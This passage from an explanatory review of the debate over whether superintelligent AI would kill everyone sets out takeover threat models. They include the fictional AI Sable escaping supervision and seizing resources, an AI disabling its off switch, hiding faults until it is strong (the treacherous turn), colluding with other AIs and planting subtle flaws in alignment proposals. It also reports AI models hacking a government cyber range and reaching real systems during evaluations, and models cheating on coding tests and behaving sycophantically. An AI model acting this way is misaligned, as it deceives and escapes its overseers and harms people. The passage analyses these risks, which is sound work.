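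Kraus's point still seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, because ice cream and birth control are examples of what happens when nobody is checking. It is a weaker objection if an AI behaves well in order to pass the tests, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Dog breeders don't face this problem because a vicious puppy doesn't know to hide its temper from them.

### Does it help that AI learns from human writing?

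Unlike squirrels, language models are trained on a large part of what people have written. Collier thinks this text encodes human values and ways of thinking, so an AI grown from it may be less alien. She finds the failures so far easy to understand. Sycophantic chatbots make money by keeping users coming back. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, acted like a jealous girlfriend when it tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

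Barnett and colleagues go through six kinds of misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitism. They find all six distinctly human.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can learn to predict kind people without becoming kind. They compare it to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say next. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and if she did, her predictions would be worse, since she might confuse one drunk with another. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but this works because their brains are alike, and a language model can't use this shortcut.

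They also point to stranger behavior. Models left to talk to each other have drifted into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. Users who hunt for weaknesses can find inputs that make a model ignore its rules, often within hours of its release. Barnett and colleagues reply that such inputs reveal little about a superintelligence, because there is no reason to expect hostile users to choose what it sees.

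The actress example shows that it is possible to imitate a feeling without having it. It is less convincing about values, because a model needs some disposition of its own when it stops predicting text and starts acting, and the ones it can already imitate are obvious candidates. Carlsmith stresses that models learn early in training what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". Squirrels acquired an urge to hoard because their ancestors had no concept of winter for selection to work with, whereas a language model has the concept of helping someone before its makers begin training it to help.

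Yudkowsky and Soares grant that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say in the supplement that it "doesn’t help much". They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. Their better argument is that the model also has the concept of pleasing the person who rates its answers. Whenever the helpful answer is also the one that people like, a model that aims to help and one that aims to please get the same ratings.

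Neither side can settle this by pointing to how a model usually behaves. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares could explain away any good behavior. They give the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She could have many motives, including poisoning everyone, but nobody should suspect her of that without specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, since counting possible motives doesn't show which are likely. But people trust the colleague partly because they know a lot about human beings, including how few of them poison cookies, and they know much less about what makes a model behave well.

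Learning that AI failures resemble human ones would also be of limited comfort. Barnett and colleagues answer that such failures are rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. But many people who trust their neighbors would still worry about a superintelligence with the character of an average person, because it might be able to take over the world and their neighbors can't.

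### Why indifference would be enough

An AI with unintended goals could kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Piper finds this convincing. An AI might want the oxygen in the atmosphere for its own purposes, run machinery that gives off a lot of heat, or stop people from building a rival.

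The book argues that very few goals are most efficiently achieved through a world of flourishing people. It compares human survival to having a prime number of stones in one's house. Nobody objects to a prime number, but people build houses for other reasons and don't count the stones. Bensinger and colleagues add that not knowing which goal an AI will have is no reason for optimism. Nobody can predict the winning lottery number either, but that doesn't give each ticket a 50% chance of winning. The lottery comparison works if training picks goals more or less at random, which the critics deny.

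Collier lists five hopes that the book tries to rebut, and finds some of the rebuttals good and others less convincing. The simplest hope is that an AI would keep people as workers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that cars caused the number of horses to fall by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, although horses could still do some farm work. The same decline would reduce today's 8.3 billion people to fewer than 1.7 billion.

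The hope for trade has more support from economics. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machines or 100 loaves of bread, while a person can make one machine or ten loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole machine for each loaf it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in bread. If the AI gives the person half a machine for each loaf, both gain.

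Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The economic argument assumes that each side keeps what it owns. An AI that could take the farmland and build something that baked a thousand loaves an hour would have no reason to buy ten from people.

People still keep horses because they like them. Soares agrees that an AI would let people live if it preferred having them around to anything it could make out of them. But getting an AI to have that preference is itself the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would enjoy being pets. Even conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that was fond of humanity might change humanity too.

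A harder objection is that a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could leave them a billionth of the universe and hardly notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would have to care in exactly the right way. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They don't predict any of these outcomes, and think it more likely that the AI would not care at all.

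The examples show that an AI with a little concern for people could still treat them badly. But people are still alive in several of them, so they are better evidence against a happy ending than for the title's claim that everyone dies. An AI that had read what people write about such futures would also know that people dread them. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on the motives training had given it.

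That is why most of the disagreement is about whether training fails to settle what goals an AI will pursue in new situations. Piper thinks it is about whether a superintelligence needs long-term goals, but that question matters somewhat less in practice now that companies are building agents anyway. Developers can tolerate being unable to read a model's weights if its good behavior usually comes from something close to the motives they intended. If it usually comes from something else, they probably wouldn't discover this from the model's behavior while it is weak.

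## Could people stop a superintelligence that had turned against them?

An AI that had learned the wrong goals would threaten humanity only if it could overcome people's efforts to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence could. Their chapter on the subject is titled "We'd Lose", and in the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 6*) they call trying to counter or contain such a machine "a dicey affair". Piper thinks this is the book's strongest argument, but Kraus thinks the book leaves the question open.

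### Cavalry, Aztecs and five-year-olds

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. One reason is that a machine could in principle think much faster than a person, because the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, they estimate that a superintelligence on existing hardware would think at least 10,000 times faster. At that rate it would do 27 years of human thinking in a day. It could also copy itself in minutes, while people need about twenty years to raise and educate an engineer. Kraus, drawing on the book, adds that it could hold far more in memory and avoid some of people's irrational habits.

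The other reason is that people could not foresee what a superintelligence would do. In a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares expect "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and say that people would be like the Aztecs facing guns. Their claim is hard to test because they do not have to name the technology.

These comparisons show that a large lead in technology wins wars, but not that a superintelligence could build up such a lead before people intervened. The cavalrymen of 1825 were as intelligent as today's soldiers, and would lose because today's soldiers have two more centuries of technology and industry behind them. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, and they also had the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies.

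Piper prefers a comparison that is more directly about intelligence. She thinks many plans for imprisoning or deceiving a superintelligence are about as good as a young child's plans for doing the same to an adult. Her five-year-old can't work out how she knows who spilled the superglue, although the child's hands are covered in it. Young children lie to one parent about what the other said, not realizing that their parents can text each other. A child who planned to trap her in a room and eat ice cream would fail, because the child doesn't know what it would take to trap an adult.

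A parent, though, also has money, car keys and a much stronger body, which a new AI would lack. It would start out on computers that people own and can inspect. But the child's main problem is that it doesn't know what gives a plan away, and people might well have the same problem with a superintelligence.

### The story of Sable

Three chapters in the middle of the book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI. Sable escapes its makers' supervision, secretly runs a copy of itself and gathers resources. It starts a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents machines so that it no longer needs people, and covers the Earth with power plants.

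Piper says Yudkowsky and Soares carefully explain that they don't expect this particular scenario and only want to show that the smartest entity around would have many ways to win.

The distinction matters because a detailed story is nearly always a bad forecast. If Sable's plan had ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, the whole plan would work only about 11% of the time. But an AI that failed at one step might be able to try another, so its overall chance of winning could be much higher. In the same way, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But a grandmaster who started without her queen would often lose to a good club player. Skill does not make up for every disadvantage, and we can't tell from the story how large Sable's would be.

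### Is intelligence the same as power?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had basically defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Presidents get things done largely because millions of people and many institutions carry out their orders, and a new AI would have nothing like that.

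*Reason* makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. If steering is part of the definition, a superintelligence is powerful by definition, and it remains unclear whether a machine that was only very clever would count as a superintelligence.

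The natural reply is that a clever machine could acquire power. If it could earn money, it could pay people to do physical work for it. Piper reported in 2025 that AI agents had already organized events and persuaded people to give them a lot of money, although they were not yet good at this. She also accepts the book's comparison with other animals. A tiger can eat a person, but people could wipe out tigers and have to work quite hard to avoid doing so by accident.

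Reason also objects that markets, societies and ecosystems respond to interventions in ways that often nobody could calculate in advance, so a superintelligence would face the same uncertainty as human planners. This seems right about running a civilization, but destroying one requires much less foresight. People can't predict ecosystems, yet the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Transformer's review. Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, argues that AI "can’t by itself build a new society", but an AI wouldn't need to build one just to get people out of its way.

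### What the December 2026 tests measured

Much of Sable's early success depends on breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through an easier network, which was small and weakly defended, with a deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy had no planted way in. The testers gave the models only a goal. Zorz (2026), in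 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

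The cost supports the book's point about copying. At the median price of $168 per run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, and nobody could hire 6,000 human experts at that price.

The conditions favored the models in several ways. The institute warns in the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect their performance in public use. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to monitor it or respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they still had no login details.

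Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Most companies also have cloud services and real users, which give an intruder more ways in but also more to work through. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and, according to Zorz, believes bigger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

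Real attacks have so far been less dramatic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, though it said none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks they face.

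The tests make the parts of Sable's story that happen on computers much more believable than they were when the book came out. But the models attacked Zero Energy because the testers told them to, and they never had to act in the physical world.

### How much would experiments slow it down?

A program can break into a network at computer speed, but nobody can grow a cell culture or build a factory that fast. A forum post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, argues that an AI might need much less data than people do to learn something, but would still need some. To design a new kind of microscopic machine, it would have to do new experiments on how the parts behave, because people do not yet know enough for it to work out the rest.

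Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would need some experiments, but they doubt that these would slow it down much. According to Kraus, they expect it to use simulations and learn more from existing observations. They also expect it to design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.

A little arithmetic shows what this dispute depends on. Suppose that a fraction f of a research project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and that an AI does the rest s times faster than people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

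1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

With s = 10,000 and f = 0.5, the project is only about twice as fast. With f = 0.1, it is about ten times as fast, so a ten-year project takes a year and eight hours. Even faster thinking would save only some of those eight hours. To finish much sooner, an AI would have to reduce the waiting, by needing fewer experiments or running more of them at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do this. Kraus accepts that their methods could produce very large speed-ups, but he suspects that machines such as microscopic self-replicating factories would still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately superhuman.

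Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that such factories already exist in nature. Algae are about a micron wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Engineers may also be able to improve on nature, because natural selection can only make small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. For example, one nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat goes down the neck and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet, because it evolved in fish, which have no necks.

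This is good evidence that tiny machines are possible, but it gives little indication of how long they would take to invent. Inventors could see from birds that flight was possible, yet they spent centuries trying to fly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it".

According to another forum post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Émile Torres calls the idea of "diamondoid bacteria", a proposed kind of tiny machine, "patently ridiculous" and cites talk of them as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI. But Sable uses laboratories that people built to do a great deal of harm before it has any such machines. A stronger reason for hope is that an AI needs electricity and chips. If it killed everyone before it could maintain power stations and chip factories by itself, it would soon stop running. It would need people until then,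 and they could use that time to try to stop it if they noticed the danger.

### Would other AIs stop it?

Sable might not be the only capable AI in the world. Kraus thinks billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that many of them might not want a single agent to take over. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also hope that many different AIs could keep one another in check.

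Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side. The AIs might instead cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

Kraus is right that a few AIs that reliably reported the others would make a conspiracy much harder. But rivalry alone would not protect people. In the 1880s the European powers watched one another closely in Africa and still divided the continent among themselves. At least some of the AIs would have to care what happened to people, so this hope still depends on solving part of the alignment problem. It also depends on the AIs being different from one another, since a million copies of one model would probably share its faults.

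### Would people take precautions?

Kraus finds the people in Sable's story implausibly careless. Sable can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was unsolved when the book came out, but its makers do no real safety testing. Hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would have made several of Sable's steps harder.

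Piper replies, in effect, that people probably wouldn't stick to even a perfect plan. She imagines security geniuses confining a superintelligence to a single server, with an off switch and carefully monitored channels. (The AI would have a reason to disable the switch, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot.) In practice, she notes, the United States has not managed to stop its most valuable chips from reaching China, and people all over the world run code from AIs on their computers without checking it.

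There is now evidence for both views. Unlike Sable's makers, OpenAI let government testers try GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Thesis9 reports that the company then launched it with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity work and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. But Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. The mistake in setting up Zero Energy was much smaller, but the people who made it were also specialists in testing dangerous models.

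## Why would there be only one chance to get it right?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Flying is much safer than it was in 1950, largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what had caused them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could make a superintelligence safe this way, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

### Before and after

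In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the periods before and after it becomes strong enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change it. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues quote the book's statement that ideas and theories "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

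Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can watch him, beat him up and take the job away, while a real dictator could send the army to intimidate parliament. Bob's good behavior in the town is therefore weak evidence of how he would behave as dictator of the country.

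Researchers could make the trial more realistic by tricking a weak AI into believing it could seize power, and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trains an AI dumb enough to be fooled, while the AI that matters will be too smart to fool (current models already recognize some tests). Researchers could also read an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do if it had the chance, but they would need a theory of how its mind works, and nobody could test that theory in advance on an AI that really could seize power. The AI might also change a great deal as it grew into a superintelligence or built its own successors. Yudkowsky and Soares say that plans to have several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

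Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's physics to show how a well-tested theory can fail. Its predictions were superb for two centuries, and one of the few hints of trouble was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that it couldn't explain. Yet anyone who used it to send cargo to another star at close to the speed of light would miss. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making such a delivery but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. To prevent that, a regulator would have had to reject the offer because of Mercury's orbit, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

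The same example can support a more hopeful view. Newton's physics was good enough to guide the first spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody had tested it on such a journey. A theory can still work in new conditions, and how badly it fails depends on how different those conditions are. So the chance of getting it right the first time depends a lot on how much the first dangerous AI differs from the last safe one.

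In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives the first try. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. In his view, people lack the kind of knowledge that other fields gained by making mistakes.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

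The book compares aligning a superintelligence to three kinds of engineering, and Kraus explains what each comparison is meant to show.

Nobody can fetch a space probe back for repairs, and many defects appear only after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software gave thrust figures in American units and another read them as metric. On the ground, this would have been a trivial bug. The comparison shows why mistakes are so serious when engineers can't reach what they built, but also that a first try can succeed. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, with Viking 1 in 1976, worked. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes manage this, but say that it takes strong theories and robust tools, and that AI researchers have neither.

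Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, which can go out of control quickly and has a narrow margin for error. When an atom in a reactor splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. Operators can control this reaction because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, arrive seconds late. If the reaction can sustain itself without those late neutrons, its power can multiply many times within a second, too quickly for anyone to respond. They think AI could have a similar threshold, where a fairly small improvement would let a system break out of containment.

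Computer security adds the problem of an opponent. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, a hacker looks for the weakest point, so a defence must hold even in bizarre cases that would never come up by accident. With a superintelligence, the opponent could be the system that engineers were trying to secure.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Their comparisons make a good case that a problem with all these features would be extremely hard, but they are weaker evidence that AI has all of them. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that the choice of comparison matters a great deal, and replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while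 the predecessors of superintelligence so far are mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. The security comparison also assumes that the AI is already hostile, which is what alignment is supposed to prevent.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Yudkowsky and Soares worry mostly about the moment when AI first becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity. Yampolskiy worries about the long run, because he thinks that control of a superintelligence would have to hold for as long as the machine existed, and that every security system eventually fails.

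Suppose the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the chance of disaster within a century is about 63%. If the risk can change, and pₖ is the risk in year k for people who have survived until then, the total risk over n years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The result depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls, and how fast.

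| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total if it goes on forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% in year 1, then 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 7% | 100% |

So a risk that never reaches zero does not have to end in disaster. If no single year is certain to be fatal and the yearly risks add up to a finite number, the overall chance of disaster stays below 100%. The yearly risks in the last row have no finite sum, because they fall more and more slowly, but the overall chance of disaster is still only 7% after a thousand years.

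Yampolskiy's argument therefore holds only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum, or at least falls slowly enough. That might happen if companies kept building new and stronger AIs, or if old ones kept rewriting themselves. But if the first superintelligence were well aligned, it could help guard against later failures, and the risk might fall faster. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the danger comes at the start. If the chance of failure then were 90%, a very low risk in every later year would hardly matter.

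### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier thinks the one-chance argument depends on a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability that is too quick for people to learn and react. If AI improves in small steps, each system will resemble the one before it, and people can learn from the weaker systems' failures. She complains that the book mentions fast takeoff in only two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would move almost immediately from a village idiot's abilities to Einstein's, but she thinks AI has spent a long time between those two levels.

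Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Collier had conflated two questions. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would already have spacecraft and much relevant experience, but they might still get only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. In the same way, studying weaker AIs can be useful without giving anyone a second try at the first AI able to take over. Harms added that Sable, the AI in the book's story, does not improve itself much until it has won. Steady progress can also be fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, extends a fairly smooth trend and still ends in an intelligence explosion.

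Collier replied in the comments that she should have been more careful with her terms, but that the book does require "a pretty radical discontinuity". In the book, Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and produces a workable escape plan. A commenter objected that Sable only does more of what current models already do, such as getting around obstacles and cheating on tests of their code. Collier asked why, in that case, lessons from those models would not help people contain Sable. She agrees that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. But she objects that the book is supposed to show that everyone will die, and she considers gradual progress a good reason to think they might not.

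Harms seems right that gradual progress does not give people a second chance. But for the title to be true, the first attempt must also fail, and practice can make a first attempt much more likely to succeed. A surgeon has one chance with each patient, but patients still prefer a surgeon who has done the operation a thousand times. It is still unclear whether working on weak AIs prepares people as well as operating on other patients prepares a surgeon, or only about as well as practicing on a dummy.

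Barnett and colleagues think there will be more than one chance. They compare AI to a genetic engineering program that makes people slightly smarter in each generation. After many generations the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else, but there would have been many opportunities along the way to notice and correct problems. They also point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not wipe out humanity either. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

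That record is evidence that companies can fix faults they can see. It is weaker evidence that they could fix an AI that hides its faults, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because they would find nothing to fix. Barnett and colleagues' method would work only if some misaligned AIs revealed themselves too early. This seems quite likely if many different AIs pass through the middle period over several years, and less likely if only a few do so over several months.

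The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related criticism in a review of the book. He thinks it skips the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. During that period, he argues, people will be able to study systems much like the first superintelligent ones and put huge numbers of AIs to work on alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with the example of a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is big enough for a coup, and the general's past loyalty does not settle what he will do then. Bensinger thinks a slower takeoff improves the odds only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

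Bensinger had also thought that MacAskill favored racing ahead. MacAskill answered that he wanted people to have the option of slowing AI down, along with many other partial measures, and that he put the risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10%. Bensinger, like Harms, had called present alignment work insufficient, which is a milder charge than calling it irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would still be insufficient after AIs had helped with it and people had gained more time, a question that is hard for MIRI to answer.

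The example of the general is also weaker than it first appears. Most generals with enough soldiers for a coup never attempt one, some because they are loyal and others because they fear rivals. Whether a general attempts a coup depends on his motives, and a ruler can learn little about those from the size of his army. The example does show that a ruler who misjudges those motives may not find out until it is too late.

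### Is progress smooth?

The evaluator METR measures AI progress mainly by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

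A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend continued from 27 hours, the horizon would reach 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and 2,700 hours after two, which is more than a working year. This growth is smooth, with no sudden jump. But if a company took six months to find and fix a serious fault in a system, that system's successors would already have about three times its horizon.

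The trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Steps in difficulty may be uneven even when the curve on this scale is smooth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

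There is also some evidence that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

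This acceleration matters to the dispute because it could turn a smooth trend into a fast takeoff, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Steady progress inside a company might therefore look sudden to the public.

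Other measurements are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures but warns that these measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, extrapolations of METR's chart gave figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

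At tenfold growth a year, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. If ability at real work stayed that far behind the benchmarks, people would have a little longer to prepare for the same future. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that ability at real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply. That would give alignment researchers considerably more time.

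Even smooth progress in ability could produce sudden changes in what AIs manage to do. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Something like this may have happened with Zero Energy, the simulated company network, which stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra.

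Both sides can use that result. A model gained a dangerous ability faster than the testers had expected, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But the testers discovered this in a simulation, and Britain's cyber security agency had time to warn companies. Barnett and colleagues expect people to learn about dangers in this way. Neither the test nor any chart of abilities, even one that shows smooth progress, shows what an AI would do once people could no longer stop it.

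### Could AIs do the alignment research?

Fast progress would be less worrying if AIs also sped up alignment research. MacAskill imagines people aligning an AI slightly less capable than themselves, using it to help align one at their own level, and then using both AIs to align a more capable one. This way, no one would ever have to align a system vastly more capable than all their helpers.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known objection is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus describes two others. They accept that AI could help researchers see what is going on inside a model, but say seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They also claim in the supplement that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. If so, even an honest AI with a correct proposal would be of little use, because people could not tell that proposal from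 the wrong ones.

This last objection has some force, because alignment proposals are harder to check than mathematical proofs. A small program can check an AI's proof of a theorem, so nobody has to trust the AI. A proposal for aligning a superintelligence usually comes with no such proof, and a failed test on a superintelligence could be disastrous. Bensinger expects that AIs slightly better than people would be stumped, confidently wrong or visibly useless, or would understand that helping was against their own interests.

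His list leaves out AIs that make modest, checkable progress. For example, researchers could hide a known flaw in a small model and see whether an AI's method finds it. They could also have one AI look for mistakes in another's proposal, since people often recognize a mistake once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. These checks wouldn't prove that a method worked on a superintelligence, but they could rule out many bad ideas, so the claim that people can't tell good ideas from bad ones seems too strong.

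METR's latest tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to alignment research than most programming is. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks, so this weakness may not last.

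While it does last, AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research. If capabilities research became five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, each generation of AI would arrive with less than half as much safety research behind it as before. MacAskill's chain would then get weaker with every link, unless companies moved people and computers from capabilities to safety.

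METR's staff easily saw that the models' evaluations were useless, which is some evidence that people can judge AI's proposals. But the flaws in those proposals were obvious. A proposal that looked excellent but had a single subtle flaw would be much harder to judge, particularly if the AI had put the flaw there on purpose.

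## Can the books' claims be tested on existing AI systems?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Testing this directly would require building one, which they wrote the book to prevent, and if they are right, nobody would survive to record the result. Any useful test therefore has to use weaker AIs, and the two sides disagree about what such tests can show.

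### Is the case unfalsifiable?

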